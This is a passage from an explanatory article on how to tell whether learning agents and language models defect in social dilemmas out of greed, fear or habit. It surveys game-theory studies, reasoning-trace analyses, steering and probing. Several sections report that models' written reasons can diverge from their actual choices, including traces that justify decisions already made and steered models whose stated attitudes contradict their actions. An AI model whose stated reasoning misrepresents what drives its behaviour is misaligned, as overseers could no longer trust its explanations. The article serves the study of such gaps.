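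In the second stage, the agent defects on a reliable cooperator even though the greed incentive is −1, so it earns less than it would by cooperating. An observer who saw only this stage might mistake the defection for greed. The fear incentive explains how the policy arose, since the first partner often defected, but the policy is now frozen and no longer protects the agent from anything.

Learning agents explore by acting at random, especially early on, so a training partner can be unreliable without being hostile. Leibo and colleagues' agents started with entirely random actions and still acted randomly 10 per cent of the time at the end of the exploration schedule. An agent trained with such a partner learns which action works best when the other agent often acts at random.

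The resulting failure is called relative overgeneralisation. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to a better one because each agent's action in the worse one does better against arbitrary actions by the others. Researchers first described it in evolutionary algorithms, and it occurs even when all agents share the same reward.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two agents and three actions, A, B and C. Both agents receive 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Against a partner that picks at random, A earns (3 − 6 − 6)/3 = −3 on average, while B and C each earn (−6 + 0 + 0)/3 = −2. Both agents therefore start to avoid A. As each agent picks A less often, A becomes even less attractive to its partner, since A is the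 best choice only if the other agent picks it more than 40 per cent of the time.

If A counts as cooperating and the other two actions as defecting, then R = 3, P = 0 and both T and S are −6. The greed incentive is −9 and the fear incentive is 6. By the formula this is a game of fear, but the only risk is that the agents fail to coordinate. Neither can exploit the other, because every outcome gives both the same reward.

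Agents can fall into this trap through a series of sensible improvements. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the Climb Game, in which two agents again earn the most if both choose A. Agents that judge actions by their average results first settle on C. One then finds that B does better against a partner playing C, and the other switches to B as well. They stop there because moving to A increases their reward only if both move at once.

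Several learning algorithms counter the problem by making each agent optimistic about its partner. Zhu and colleagues describe one that updates its estimates only when results are better than expected, and another that learns more slowly from bad results than from good ones. Their own method, MaxMax Q-Learning, estimates the range of situations that could follow an action and learns from the best of them.

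Researchers can also test whether greed sustained agents' defection by retraining them with an optimistic algorithm that remembers only the best result of each action. In a matrix game, such a learner compares T with R and ignores P and S. It will cooperate in the Stag Hunt, where T is 3 and R is 4, and defect in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the retrained agents stop defecting, greed was not sustaining the defection. The test doesn't show whether the original partner was a real threat or merely exploring.

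#### A failure to hunt with no partner to fear

In three of the eight versions of Yasir and colleagues' Stag Hunt on a grid, agents learned to defect by gathering plants instead of hunting. They kept gathering even beside a trained hunter, although two hunters earned several times as much.

Yasir and colleagues also trained a single policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward, and it did about as badly in the same three versions. A single controller has no partner to exploit or fear, so the difficulty probably lies in learning to catch a stag that moves at random, not in fear of the partner.

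The single controller may have failed partly for reasons that don't apply to the separate agents. It has to choose among 25 pairs of actions at each step, while each separate agent chooses among five actions, and its results varied widely between runs even in the simplest version. Still, a controller without a partner fails in the same places, so the separate agents' failure to hunt is weak evidence of fear.

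### Learning rules that ignore the partner

Some learning rules are simple enough that we can check every step for a motive. In 2002, the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied agents that repeat an action if its payoff exceeded a fixed aspiration level and avoid it otherwise. The agents use only their own past choices and payoffs. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated and extended this work.

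After each round, the agent subtracts its aspiration from its payoff and divides the result by the largest absolute difference the game allows between the two. This gives a stimulus between −1 and 1. A positive stimulus moves the probability of repeating the action towards 1, and a negative one moves it towards 0. The size of the step is the product of the learning rate, the absolute value of the stimulus and the remaining distance to 1 or 0.

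The table shows one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The agent has an aspiration of 2, a learning rate of 0.5 and a 50 per cent initial probability of cooperating.

| Agent | Partner | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | −1 | 25% |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 1 | 25% |
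| Defects | Defects | 1 | −0.5 | 62.5% |

The agent becomes more likely to defect after exploiting a cooperator, which looks like greed, and after being exploited, which looks like fear. But it has no estimate of what its partner will do next, and it need not be told that it has a partner. After mutual defection (last row), an agent that feared exploitation would have reason to keep defecting, but this one becomes more likely to cooperate because its payoff of 1 is below its aspiration.

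Izquierdo and colleagues found that the same payoffs can lead to very different behaviour. With the settings in the table, both agents were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a learning rate of 1/16, they were cooperating only about 37 per cent of the time after more than two million rounds.

Lowering the aspiration to 0.5 makes mutual defection satisfactory too. Agents that started by cooperating 90 per cent of the time then ended in mutual cooperation in about 70 per cent of runs and in mutual defection in the rest. If the agents occasionally chose the wrong action, cooperation eventually broke down, because one mistaken defection is enough to upset mutual cooperation, while both agents must cooperate at once to upset mutual defection. The greed and fear incentives were both 1 in all these runs, so they cannot explain why some runs ended in cooperation and others in defection.

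#### Different effects of greed and fear in a population

Greed and fear can also affect a group differently even when its members do not distinguish between them. In simulations by Kitts and colleagues, each agent on a grid plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its eight neighbours, then copies the most successful neighbour if that neighbour did better than it did. Kitts and colleagues fixed R − P at 8, varied greed and fear separately up to 8, and ran each combination 1,000 times from each of five initial levels of cooperation.

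When greed was high, changing fear had almost no effect on how many agents cooperated. This is because cooperators on the grid survive in clusters, and those in the middle of a large cluster meet only other cooperators. A cooperator at the edge earns less because of its defecting neighbours, but it can copy a successful cooperator further in. It switches to defecting only if a neighbouring defector earns more than that inner cooperator, which depends on greed and not on fear.

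Some effects were also hard to reverse. With greed at 3.4, lowering fear from 2.0 to 1.9 let cooperation spread across the grid, and raising it back to 2.0 did not undo this. Raising greed from 4 to 6 destroyed small clusters of cooperators, and lowering it again did not bring them back.

The agents only copy their neighbours, but someone who saw only the overall cooperation rates might conclude that they were more greedy than fearful, or that they had learned to trust one another. The overall rates in a group of trained agents could mislead researchers in the same way, so a claim about motives needs tests of individual agents with scripted partners, such as those in the earlier table of predictions.

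### Language models and familiar games

Many textbooks describe the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually explaining that a rational player defects. A language model may repeat this answer without checking whether it fits the payoffs in the prompt.

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for this by altering the payoffs, the names of the actions, or both. Models released in 2024 and 2025 played 16 rounds against copies of themselves and against simple programs. The prompt stated the payoffs and told each model to maximise its points.

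| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed incentive | Fear incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Altered payoffs (Stag Hunt) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The altered payoffs remove the greed incentive but leave the fear incentive unchanged, so a model that still defects could be acting out of fear or repeating the textbook answer. The table below gives three models' average scores against copies of themselves, using the simplest prompt. Mutual defection throughout gives 32 points in both games, while mutual cooperation throughout gives 64 in the original game and 96 in the altered one.

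| Model | Original payoffs | Altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning | 32 | 68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the payoffs in at least some games, although it seemed to defect out of habit in the original game. There it scored 32 against both its copy and a program that always defected. It scored 63.4 against a program that alternated between the two moves, close to the 64 it would have earned by defecting in every round. With the altered payoffs, it scored 68 against its copy, which is possible only if both copies often cooperated.

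DeepSeek R1 changed much less. In the altered game, the expected gain from defecting in a single round is 1 − 3p, where p is the probability the model assigns to its partner cooperating, so defecting is better only if p is below one third. DeepSeek R1 may have assigned a probability that low, or it may have repeated a familiar pattern. Stating in the prompt that the partner had already cooperated would distinguish between these explanations.

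The evidence on action names is less reliable. Georgousis and colleagues report that when they replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with the names of Stag Hunt moves and kept the original payoffs, stronger models remained largely stable while weaker ones became less consistent. However, in their results for this version, many pairs of copies score 96 points each, although two players can average at most 64 under the original payoffs. The scores match the Stag Hunt payoffs, so they cannot show how the new names alone affected the models.

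*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) makes a stronger change to the payoffs. In one variant of a repeated dilemma, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does, so greed and fear are both negative. The benchmark classifies each model's behaviour as following the payoffs, following the script or mixed. A separate variant changes the wording and shifts the numbers. A model that defects when greed and fear are both negative is not maximising its payoff. A memorised answer becomes a much more likely explanation, although trying to finish ahead of the partner could also lead the model to defect.

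### Unable or unwilling

An agent that fails to cooperate may not know how. *CooperBench* (2026) studies pairs of coding agents working on shared projects and traces their failures to three weaknesses: they did not pass on key information, did not keep their promises, and did not anticipate what their partners were doing. An agent that loses track of its commitments will break them without gaining anything, even though the broken promises look like betrayal.

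*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates inability from unwillingness by automating half of the task. Language models need information that other models hold, so they must request it and answer requests from others, and they lose nothing by sharing. In one condition, a program makes all the requests, so any remaining shortfall comes from models not sharing. In another, a program answers every request, so any shortfall comes from models asking badly or making errors when submitting their work.

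When requests were automated, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini completed fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks that perfect play would have completed, compared with more than 90 per cent when answers were automated. They could do their own part of the work but did not help others. GPT-4.1-mini achieved less than 30 per cent even when every request succeeded, so a low score in the full task would be weak evidence about its willingness to cooperate.

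The paper concludes that the first three models mainly fail to cooperate. This is probably right, though the second condition tests whether a model can request and submit information, not whether it can notice and answer a request. Greed and fear are poor explanations in either case, because sharing doesn't reduce a model's payoff, whether or not its partner shares.

### Checks to run before naming a motive

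Four checks can reveal whether defection came from the learning process.

1. **Train with several random seeds and network sizes.** A seed fixes the random numbers used in a training run, including the network's starting values. If some seeds produce cooperators and others defectors, the payoffs alone don't explain the defection. Yasir and colleagues used five runs per version. Five defecting runs out of five still leave considerable doubt, because this would happen 5 per cent of the time even if only 55 per cent of all possible runs led to defection. Changing the network size tests whether defection depends on how much the agent can learn.

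2. **Continue training with a cooperative partner.** This is most informative in a game without greed, since defecting on a cooperator pays in the others. The agent must also keep exploring. Take the Stag Hunt learner from earlier, which values cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.8, and suppose each new payoff moves the estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards it. With a reliable partner, defecting is worth 3, and the estimate for cooperating passes 3 after nine attempts. An agent that acts at random in 10 per cent of rounds cooperates in 5 per cent of them, so it needs about 180 rounds. Without exploration it never tries cooperating, and defects for ever.

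3. **Change the names of the actions and the payoffs.** This check is for language models, because a reinforcement-learning agent's actions have no names. Researchers should change the names and payoffs separately as well as together, and include a version in which cooperating is always better.

4. **Test whether the agent can cooperate.** A language model can be told to cooperate, and if it then succeeds, it had the ability. For a reinforcement-learning agent, researchers can remove the reward for defecting and train it further. The new agents that Yasir and colleagues trained this way went on hunting much of the time after the reward for plants returned, which shows that the networks could learn to hunt. It doesn't show that the original plant-gatherers already knew how.

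More training cannot replace these checks. Yasir and colleagues searched for better training settings and then trained for twelve times as many updates as before, but the agents still gathered plants. Starting the agents off as hunters did change the outcome.

### Whether a habit can deserve its incentive's name

One could argue that a habit of defecting is still fearful if fear produced it. If researchers retrain the Stag Hunt learner with the same unreliable partner but raise S to equal P, cooperating earns 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 and defecting still earns 1.8, so the agent learns to cooperate. The fear incentive was therefore a cause of the original defection, and it seems reasonable to name the habit after its cause. People similarly say that someone bitten by a dog in childhood avoids dogs out of fear, even if that person no longer thinks about the bite.

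This way of speaking is useful to designers, who choose the payoffs and training partners and want to know which to change. It also suits agents that never stop learning, because they will eventually respond if their partner becomes reliable, and so over a long enough period they behave much as fearful agents would.

Calling a frozen policy fearful, though, leads to a wrong prediction. An agent that defects out of fear should cooperate once it has good evidence that its partner is reliable, but the frozen policy keeps defecting. The comparison with the dog also fails here, because the person reacts to a sign of danger and walks calmly past a cat. A policy that defected only when its partner showed signs of aggression could more reasonably be called fearful than one that defects on everyone.

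One also cannot assume that the incentive present in training produced the habit. Yasir and colleagues' games have a fear incentive, and their agents defected, but a controller with no partner to fear also defected. To call a habit fearful because of its origin, one needs evidence that the agent would have learned to cooperate without the fear incentive, as the Stag Hunt learner does when S rises to P.

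## Reading stated reasons and internal states in language-model agents

Language models can give reasons for their choices, which reinforcement-learning agents can't. Many write a reasoning trace before answering, and experimenters can also ask for a short justification. Researchers with access to the model itself can examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A stated reason may not be what produced the choice, so if a model writes that it defected because its partner was bound to defect, that doesn't establish that it acted out of fear.

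### Sorting stated reasons into categories

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, developed a method that several later studies use. Seven copies of a language model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined either a group with rewards and punishments or one without them, decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute, and explained its decisions. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

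A second model, GPT-4o, then read each explanation and picked all the categories that applied from a list of 15. The table compares o1-mini, which defected more as the game went on, with models that cooperated more. It includes only figures with a published confidence interval, because some of the figures without one exceed the total for their own group of categories.

| Reason given for the size of a contribution | Increasingly cooperative models | Increasingly defecting model |
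|---|---|---|
| Any economic reason | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Game-theoretic equilibrium | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Free-riding | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Any reason to do with risk | 25.8% | 6.3% |

Cooperators and defectors gave economic reasons almost equally often, so a model that writes about its payoff will not necessarily defect. The defecting model mentioned free-riding far more often and risk less often. This looks like greed rather than fear, but the categories were not designed to separate the two.

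"Free-riding" is the category closest to greed, but no category covers the fear of being exploited. "Risk aversion" means preferring predictable outcomes, and "retaliation avoidance" means fearing punishment, which is usually a reason to contribute. "Payoff maximization" fits both exploiting cooperators and protecting oneself from defectors.

The game doesn't separate greed from fear either. As in the earlier linear public good, an agent gains the same amount by keeping a token whatever the others do (about 0.77 in a group of seven without rewards and punishments). In one explanation, o1-mini noted that other agents had usually contributed about 10 tokens and that nothing forced anyone to cooperate, then contributed nothing. The first observation suggests greed and the second could support either motive, but neither affects which choice earns more.

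Tewolde and colleagues revised the list for their tests of language models in four dilemmas and used GPT-5.2 as the judge. Their new categories include "trust evaluation", which applies to any assessment of whether the other player can be trusted. A trace therefore gets this label whether the model concludes that it can trust the other player or that it can't, although only the second conclusion suggests fear.

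In the public goods game, about 90 per cent of explanations referred to the model's own payoff. Some of these may only repeat the instructions, because the models were prompted to maximise their own points. The models almost never mentioned wanting to beat the other player. This is weak evidence that such a wish, rather than greed or fear, did not drive their choices, a possibility that the choices alone could not rule out.

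#### What a trace contains that its category leaves out

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, used 17 categories to classify the reasoning traces of nine models that were told how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own. As the similarity score rose, the argument that both players would reach the same decision appeared in more traces, up to 96 per cent, and most models cooperated more. They rarely mentioned the group's total payoff and usually presented cooperation as the best choice for themselves.

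Individual traces contain more information about greed and fear than the categories do. In one trace from the Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), GPT-5.4 mini compared 3 with 2 (the greed incentive) and 1 with 0 (the fear incentive), and defected because defecting gave the higher payoff in both cases.

In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that its partner was 80 per cent similar. It first worked out that defecting was better whatever its partner did, then argued that both players would recognise defection as the dominant choice and defect. If a player expects its partner to defect, only the fear incentive matters. But the model formed this expectation after it had already found defecting better, so the expectation was not its reason for defecting.

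In another trace with the same similarity score, Claude assumed an 80 per cent chance that its partner would make the same choice. It calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 on average and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated.

For each trace, a judge could therefore also record what the model predicts its partner will do, and whether it made this prediction before or after choosing its own move. The prediction gives a value for p, which the earlier formula uses to calculate the shares of greed and fear. The order shows whether the prediction could have influenced the choice. Both are useful only if the trace reflects how the model reached its decision.

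### When words and choices part

Several studies have found that reasoning traces can be unreliable. Lanham and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), for example, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer early and that the rest of the text has little effect on it. Later sentences may then justify a decision the model has already made.

Some stated reasons also make little sense in the game. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one action was better whatever the other player did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable", even though being unpredictable has no value in such a game.

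In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made a model's words and choices move in opposite directions using activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations. To find a pattern for forgiveness, they had Qwen 2.5-7B, a small language model, write forgiving and unforgiving responses to the same questions, then took the average difference between the activations.

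Adding this pattern led a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, to rate the model's explanations as more forgiving. But the model acted less forgivingly in a trust game with a partner that had previously betrayed it. It wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent only about $30 of its $100. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, a similar pattern for altruism tripled the judge's rating but raised the payment by only 50%.

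A researcher who read only the explanations would have misjudged how forgiving the model was. Steering is unusual, though, and strong steering made the model less coherent in general. The experiment shows that a model's stated attitude can differ from its behaviour, but not how often this happens in normal use.

### Belief and action, sentence by sentence

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed a model's expectations and intended action throughout its reasoning. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. It played 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, 50 against each of five fixed opponents:

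- one that always cooperated
- one that always defected
- one that chose at random
- tit-for-tat, which copies the model's previous move
- grim trigger, which cooperates until the model defects once and then defects for ever

Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt gave the length only as a 70 per cent chance of another round. It contained the last ten rounds and a question about which action best served the model's "long-run interest". It didn't include the opponent's strategy.

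Tirapongprasert and colleagues divided each trace into sentences. After each sentence, they cut off the rest of the trace and asked the model two multiple-choice questions about which of the five strategies the opponent was using and whether the model itself would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each option, which shows how its answers changed as it reasoned.

The table gives the results before and after reasoning, averaged over all rounds. It leaves out grim trigger because the best move against that opponent changes after the first defection.

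| Opponent | Probability of defecting before reasoning | Probability of defecting after reasoning | Opponent identified correctly after reasoning | Point in the trace where the belief settled (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 27% | 83% | 88% | 40% |
| Always defects | 34% | 94% | 96% | 29% |
| Random | 32% | 87% | 26% | 67% |
| Tit-for-tat | 29% | 65% | 51% | 88% |

Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperating about equally with all four opponents. Reasoning made it more likely to defect against each of them. It usually settled on a belief about its opponent well before it settled on an action (at a median of 98 per cent of the way through the trace).

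For every opponent, changes in belief also predicted later changes in the intended action better than changes in the intended action predicted later changes in belief. The difference was largest for the opponents that always cooperated or always defected, which the model could identify most easily. This kind of analysis shows which change tends to come first, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the action, because something else could influence both.

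#### Defecting on a partner that always cooperates

Against the opponent that always cooperated, the model's confidence in the right answer rose from 65 per cent in the first ten rounds to almost 100 per cent in the last ten. Its probability of defecting rose from 60 to 98 per cent. In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23.

Fear of exploitation predicts the opposite, since the model was increasingly sure that its opponent would cooperate. Habit is also a poor explanation, because the model's probability of defecting was sometimes only 10 to 20 per cent in early rounds where it misidentified this opponent. The model seems to have responded to the greed incentive.

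But the greed incentive was 2 in every round, so it can't explain by itself why defection increased. The model's fear of punishment may have weakened. Until the model defects, grim trigger behaves exactly like an unconditional cooperator. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, always defecting earns 16.7 on average against the unconditional cooperator and 7.3 against grim trigger, while always cooperating earns 10 against either. Of these two plans, always defecting is better if the model assigns a probability above 29 per cent to its opponent being the unconditional cooperator. Fear of punishment is a reason to cooperate, unlike the fear incentive P − S, which is a reason to defect.

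The model's instructions are another possible explanation. A model that defects because its prompt tells it to serve its long-run interest is responding to T − R, but it might not do so without that instruction. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test a different prompt.

#### Mistaking tit-for-tat for a defector

Tit-for-tat produced the opposite problem. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defected, and the model's own probability of defecting rose from 55 to 73 per cent. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where it ended with the wrong answer, it had given the right one earlier in the trace.

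After a mutual defection, a player that returns to cooperating with tit-for-tat loses the next round but can then expect mutual cooperation, for an average total of 7, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect. Cooperating would earn nothing against an opponent that always defects. Defecting was therefore a mistake against the model's actual opponent, but a sensible defence against the opponent it believed it faced. One would expect this from an agent that responds to the fear incentive, although a wish to retaliate would lead to the same moves.

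Because the opponents are fixed, the researchers know the right answer and can tell a mistaken belief from a poor choice. But the model might reason differently against opponents that learn, and the study covers only one model of moderate size.

### Words that never reach the trace

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas that influence a model without appearing in its trace. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a layer's activations would, on average, affect the words the model goes on to produce. For each position in the trace, the lens ranks the words the model is inclined to use. The researchers counted how often words from seven families appeared in the top 20.

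| Family | Examples | Rounds in which the words appeared in the activations but not in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | vulnerable, sucker, naive, selfish | 96.9% |
| Exploitation | exploit, exploiting, exploited | 73.9% |
| Punishment | punish, retaliate, vengeance | 70.6% |
| Risk | risk, gamble, betrayal | 46.8% |
| Reciprocity | mirror, mutual, forgive | 2.4% |

In one round against a tit-for-tat opponent, words about exploitation appeared in the model's activations 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before it first wrote "exploit". The model went on to conclude that its opponent was trying to punish and exploit it, and defected.

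Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the missing ideas as including fear of exploitation and punishment. The exploitation family could be read this way, but its words don't show who is exploiting whom. They were least common against the opponent that always defected, appearing in 13.9 per cent of the segments into which the researchers divided each trace. If the words reflected fear, they should be common there, because that opponent would exploit any attempt to cooperate. They were more common against the random opponent (25.4 per cent) and the one that always cooperated (22.7 per cent), both of which the model could exploit. This pattern suggests greed at least as much as fear.

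The victim family looks more like fear, and its words were most common near the start of the trace. But "selfish" could describe either player, and "sucker" is part of the standard name for the payoff S. A model trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma may associate "sucker" with the game without representing itself as a potential victim.

A word can also be readable in the activations without affecting the model's choice. The researchers removed individual sentences from traces, which changed the model's predictions for later sentences, so parts of the written reasoning influenced what followed. But they did not alter any internal state. They suggest removing these families from the activations next, to test whether the model still defects without them.

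### Altering altruism, expectations and fear

Other researchers have altered internal states directly. Sun and Zhang came closest to separating the ingredients of greed and fear, by steering a model's own altruism and its expectations of others. Increasing its altruism raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. They also had the model predict how generous another player would be towards it. Steering with a pattern built from expectations changed these predictions more than steering with the pattern for its own altruism.

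The model therefore seems to represent "I am generous" and "others are generous" in partly different ways. This matters for distinguishing agents like the earlier optimist and pessimist, which differ only in what they expect. If researchers can change a model's expectations without changing its preferences, they can test whether its expectations cause it to defect.

Sun and Zhang tested how the expectation pattern changed the model's predictions, but not how it changed the model's own moves. A further experiment could apply the pattern in the Stag Hunt and Chicken, where a higher p should have opposite effects on whether a payoff-maximising model cooperates. If the model cooperated more in both games, the pattern would probably be making it more generous as well as raising p.

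That problem already arises in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers built an altruism pattern from a game in which one player decides how much money to give another, then used it to steer the model as an investor in a trust game. The model invested 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent when steered towards altruism, and 2.8 per cent when steered away from it.

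An investor may send money out of generosity or because it expects a good return. Under the usual rules, even a selfish investor gains if it expects to get back more than a third of the tripled sum. The fall to 2.8 per cent could mean that the model expected little in return and had been investing mainly out of generosity, or that the steering reduced its trust as well as its altruism.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, tried to induce fear and five other emotions in small models. They built patterns for these emotions from people's descriptions of emotional events and applied them to the models during games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The patterns changed the models' choices, but the effects were often unstable and did not always match what people would do.

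The fear pattern probably did not induce anything like fear. To check, Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time and asked the models to name their current emotion. The table shows the number of layers, out of the 88 tested, where the intended emotion became the most likely answer.

| Steering strength | Anger | Happiness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 24 | 0 |
| 20 | 23 | 29 | 2 |
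| 40 | 25 | 24 | 7 |

The main experiments used strengths of 0.6 to 1.5 but steered the middle third of the layers at once, which could have a larger effect. A model's report of its emotions may also be inaccurate. The fear pattern comes from descriptions of all kinds of frightening events, so even if it reliably made a model report fear, it would represent fear in general. To explain defection, the fear has to be about being exploited by the partner.

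### Judging an agent by its own beliefs

As the tit-for-tat games show, a choice that looks irrational or hostile may be reasonable for an agent that has misread the situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied this idea to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating a grid with walls. The experiment had no other agent, so it did not involve greed or fear.

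Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads information from a larger network's activations, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The map showed the approximate positions of the agent and its destination but few details of the walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves according to this map and compared them with the moves the model made.

On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue its goal.

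The evidence for this is limited. About 87 per cent of the moves were optimal in the real grid, so the real grid explained the model's behaviour better than the decoded beliefs did. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced each blurry position to a single square. Some mistakes would also match the map by chance, since in open parts of a grid two of the four moves are often equally good.

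They also found that reading information from a network is easier than changing its behaviour. Replacing activations in one layer at the positions where the probe worked did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. So the probe may have been reading a copy of the information that the model did not use to choose its move.

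In a social dilemma, researchers would decode p, the model's belief about how likely its partner is to cooperate. Fear would plausibly explain defection in the Stag Hunt if the model defected mainly when its decoded p was low, but not if it defected as often when p was high. The same approach could work for a reinforcement-learning agent that gives no reasons. In Gathering, for example, researchers could use a probe to test whether the agent's network represents how likely its rival is to fire. They would then have to alter that representation to find out whether the agent uses it.

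### Agents told to be greedy or afraid

Researchers can also assign a motive by instruction. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) defined six kinds of uncooperative behaviour and had language models act them out. Two correspond roughly to greed and fear. In "greedy exploitation", an agent takes more than its fair share of a common resource. In "panic buying", it defects early because it fears others will defect first. The definition of panic buying draws on research by Schopler and colleagues on fear and greed between groups of people.

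One model wrote several plans for each behaviour, which were then checked, scored and revised in separate steps. The best plan became part of the instructions for one of four agents sharing a resource, such as a fish stock. A typical greedy plan was to take 25 units in each of the first five rounds, then whatever was left. The prompt also included instructions to be openly selfish and to ignore sustainability.

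Three human raters then judged whether the recorded games showed the intended behaviour. They found greedy exploitation in all five of the games meant to show it, and panic buying in four of five. A difference of one game doesn't show that fear is harder to imitate than greed.

The ratings show that the agents behaved and spoke as instructed, but not that a gain or a threat motivated them. The greedy agent's plan was set before the game began and specified how much to take, so the agent did not need to work out whether taking more would benefit it. Similarly, panic buying could start when the stock fell below a set level. An agent following that rule would panic-buy when fish were scarce even if every other agent had cooperated.

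It would be a better test to tell agents which outcome to care about without prescribing their moves. Researchers could tell one agent to exploit cooperators whenever this raises its payoff and another to defect only when it expects exploitation, then check whether a judge or probe can distinguish the two by their traces or activations. They would first have to confirm that the agents' choices in the Stag Hunt and Chicken match the instructions, because a model can describe itself as frightened and still play greedily.
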